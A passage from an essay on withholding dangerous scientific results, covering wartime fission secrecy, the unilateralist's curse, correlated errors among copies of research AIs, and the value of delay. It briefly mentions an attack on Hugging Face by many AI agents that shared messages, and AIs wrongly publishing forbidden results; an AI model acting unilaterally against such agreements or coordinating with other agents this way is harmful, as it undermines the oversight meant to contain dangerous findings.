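Agreement came only after war had begun. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized a committee to review papers on fission before American journals decided whether to print them. A journal could publish a withheld paper after the war with its original date of receipt, so authors kept their claim to priority and lost one of their strongest reasons to refuse. But the literature already contained about a hundred papers on fission, and in June 1940 the *Physical Review* still printed the discovery of the first element beyond uranium, to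 the dismay of British physicists.

People most often credit the secrecy with keeping German physicists from learning that graphite was a practical material for a reactor. Fermi's group found in 1940 that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, and Szilard pressed his colleagues not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result, so the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. If the American figure had been in print, Bothe's error would have been easy to spot.

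The historian Mark Walker disputes how much this mattered. His *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) shows that German army officials knew purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive. Even so, the episode is the best case for partial secrecy, because one withheld measurement may have slowed a rival that had read everything else.

Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

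### When any one group can publish

Joliot's group could end the arrangement alone, while keeping it required everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyze this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of $n$ groups independently has a probability $p$ of publishing, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of continuing past an agreed stopping point, the chance that at least one continues is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, each group's chance would have to be about 0.26%.

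A harmful result can be published even if no group is reckless or selfish. Bostrom and colleagues assume that every group wants the best outcome for everyone, but that each estimates the value of publishing with some error and publishes if its estimate is positive. When publishing would do harm, most groups will see that, but the result is still published if the most optimistic group's estimate is positive. Adding more well-meaning groups makes this mistake more likely.

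Groups can share their evidence before any of them acts, or leave the decision to a vote or a common authority. A group that can do neither can consider what it would mean if it were the only group in favor of acting, and require a larger expected benefit before it goes ahead.

To see how the last remedy works, suppose publishing would do 16.4 points of harm, and each group's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each group then has a 5% chance of estimating a benefit. If every group that estimates a benefit publishes, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. Requiring an estimate above about 11.5 points lowers that chance to 5%. The higher threshold does little to prevent beneficial publication. If publishing would instead do 16.4 points of good, a single group would still exceed the threshold 69% of the time, and at least one of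 the 20 almost certainly would.

This works only when the groups judge separately and one publication is enough to bring the benefit. A shared bias toward caution would keep good results from everyone. Letting any group veto publication has the opposite fault, because the most pessimistic group then decides.

Joliot's refusal only partly fits the model. He may have been too optimistic about the consequences, but he also thought the secret was already out. After he refused, the Columbia teams, like the directors of the ten laboratories, saw little to gain from holding back alone, and they released their papers.

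### Twenty copies of one AI

The 64% figure assumes that the decisions are independent. Research AIs may run on the same model, or on different models trained on similar text with similar methods. If so, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose 20 AIs each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. They may all decide independently, four developers may each run five copies that always decide alike, or all 20 may be copies that always decide alike. The table compares letting any AI publish alone with requiring a majority.

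| | Any AI can publish | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent AIs | 64% | less than one in a billion |
| Four groups of five identical copies | 19% | about 0.05% |
| 20 identical copies | 5% | 5% |

Shared training makes a breach less likely when any AI can act alone. It also makes voting useless in the extreme case of identical copies, because all 20 vote the same way. In every row of the first column, an average of one AI publishes. A typical breach involves one or two AIs when they are independent, and all 20 when they are identical copies.

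Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they receive different instructions and their output is partly random. The attack on Hugging Face involved far too many agents to be explained by independent lapses among AIs that rarely misbehave, but the agents shared messages as well as training.

A developer who finds a flaw shared by every copy of an AI can fix it everywhere, but a user who finds it first can exploit any copy. Because copies share flaws, a community that wants a real second opinion on a dangerous finding needs reviewers who differ from the AI that produced it, such as people or models with different training. The number of AIs also matters. If each of ten thousand independent runs had even a 0.05% chance of publishing, at least one publication would be more than 99% likely.

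### How soon someone else finds it

If everyone in a group does hold back, the benefit depends on how soon people outside the group reach the same result. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He also argued that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too, had they not stopped when they saw the first announcement.

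Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries. Two people or groups made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and four or more in the remaining 34. The discoveries came within a single year in about a fifth of the cases and were ten years or more apart in about a third.

For a forbidden result, the time between the first and second discovery matters more than the number of discoverers. If the second comes within weeks, abstaining achieves almost nothing, as with the neutrons from fission, which groups in Paris and at Columbia found at nearly the same time. If the gap is ten years, the first group's silence could have kept the result out of reach for that long. Merton and Barber's figures can't give a typical delay, however, because they include only results that were found more than once and so leave out any that nobody else would have found for a century.

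Derek de Solla Price suggested a way around this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples are touched by no one, 368 by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. The last two numbers are close to Merton and Barber's 179 and 51.

In Price's model, if one person declines to pick an apple, there is about a 37% chance that nobody else reaches for it and it stays on the tree for that round. The comparison is rough because scientists, unlike the blindfolded pickers, can see which problems are promising and crowd around them. This lowers the figure for a famous conjecture and raises it for an obscure one.

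The number of groups able to do the work also matters. Many laboratories could repeat the early fission experiments within days of hearing about them, but few can attempt a mirror-image ribosome, which Zhu's laboratory has worked on for about a decade. If a leading group in such a small field stopped, the result might be delayed by years. Research AIs could shorten that delay by giving many more groups the necessary skill. Thousands of agents that read the same papers on the same day would probably also find the same things at about the same time.

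### The case for delay

Postponing a forbidden result can be worth a great deal even if it is certain to arrive eventually. The delay spares people who would have been harmed in the meantime and gives others time to prepare. Suppose a countermeasure has a 5% chance of becoming ready each year. If an agreement postpones the result from year 10 to year 20, the chance that the countermeasure is ready by then rises from about 40% to about 64%.

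That calculation assumes that people use the time. Fady's organization, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has drawn up questions that laboratories could answer without moving closer to mirror life, such as whether the immune system would detect mirror-image components. The answers could strengthen the case for a permanent stop or show that the 2024 warning was too pessimistic. Zhu hopes for enzymes that could find and destroy mirror-image material in the environment. Kalra and colleagues expect less from countermeasures and would use them only as a limited fallback, and this makes the delay more valuable.

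Delay also has drawbacks. Patients may wait longer for drugs, and if only careful researchers hold back, careless ones can reach the result first. Szilard changed course because of this second risk. By the summer of 1939 he was helping Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb, and he then worked on the American one. A laboratory that abstains from a forbidden result could face the same choice if it came to believe that a rival outside the agreement was close to reaching it.

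A stop on one line of work also becomes less useful as other lines advance. If nobody builds a mirror ribosome for 15 years while synthetic cells become routine, the ribosome may be nearly all that is missing. Someone who broke the agreement in year 15 might then need only a few months of further work, compared with decades for someone who broke it in the first year. A community that relies on a stopping point should therefore check regularly how much work remains beyond it, and move the stopping point earlier if too little remains.
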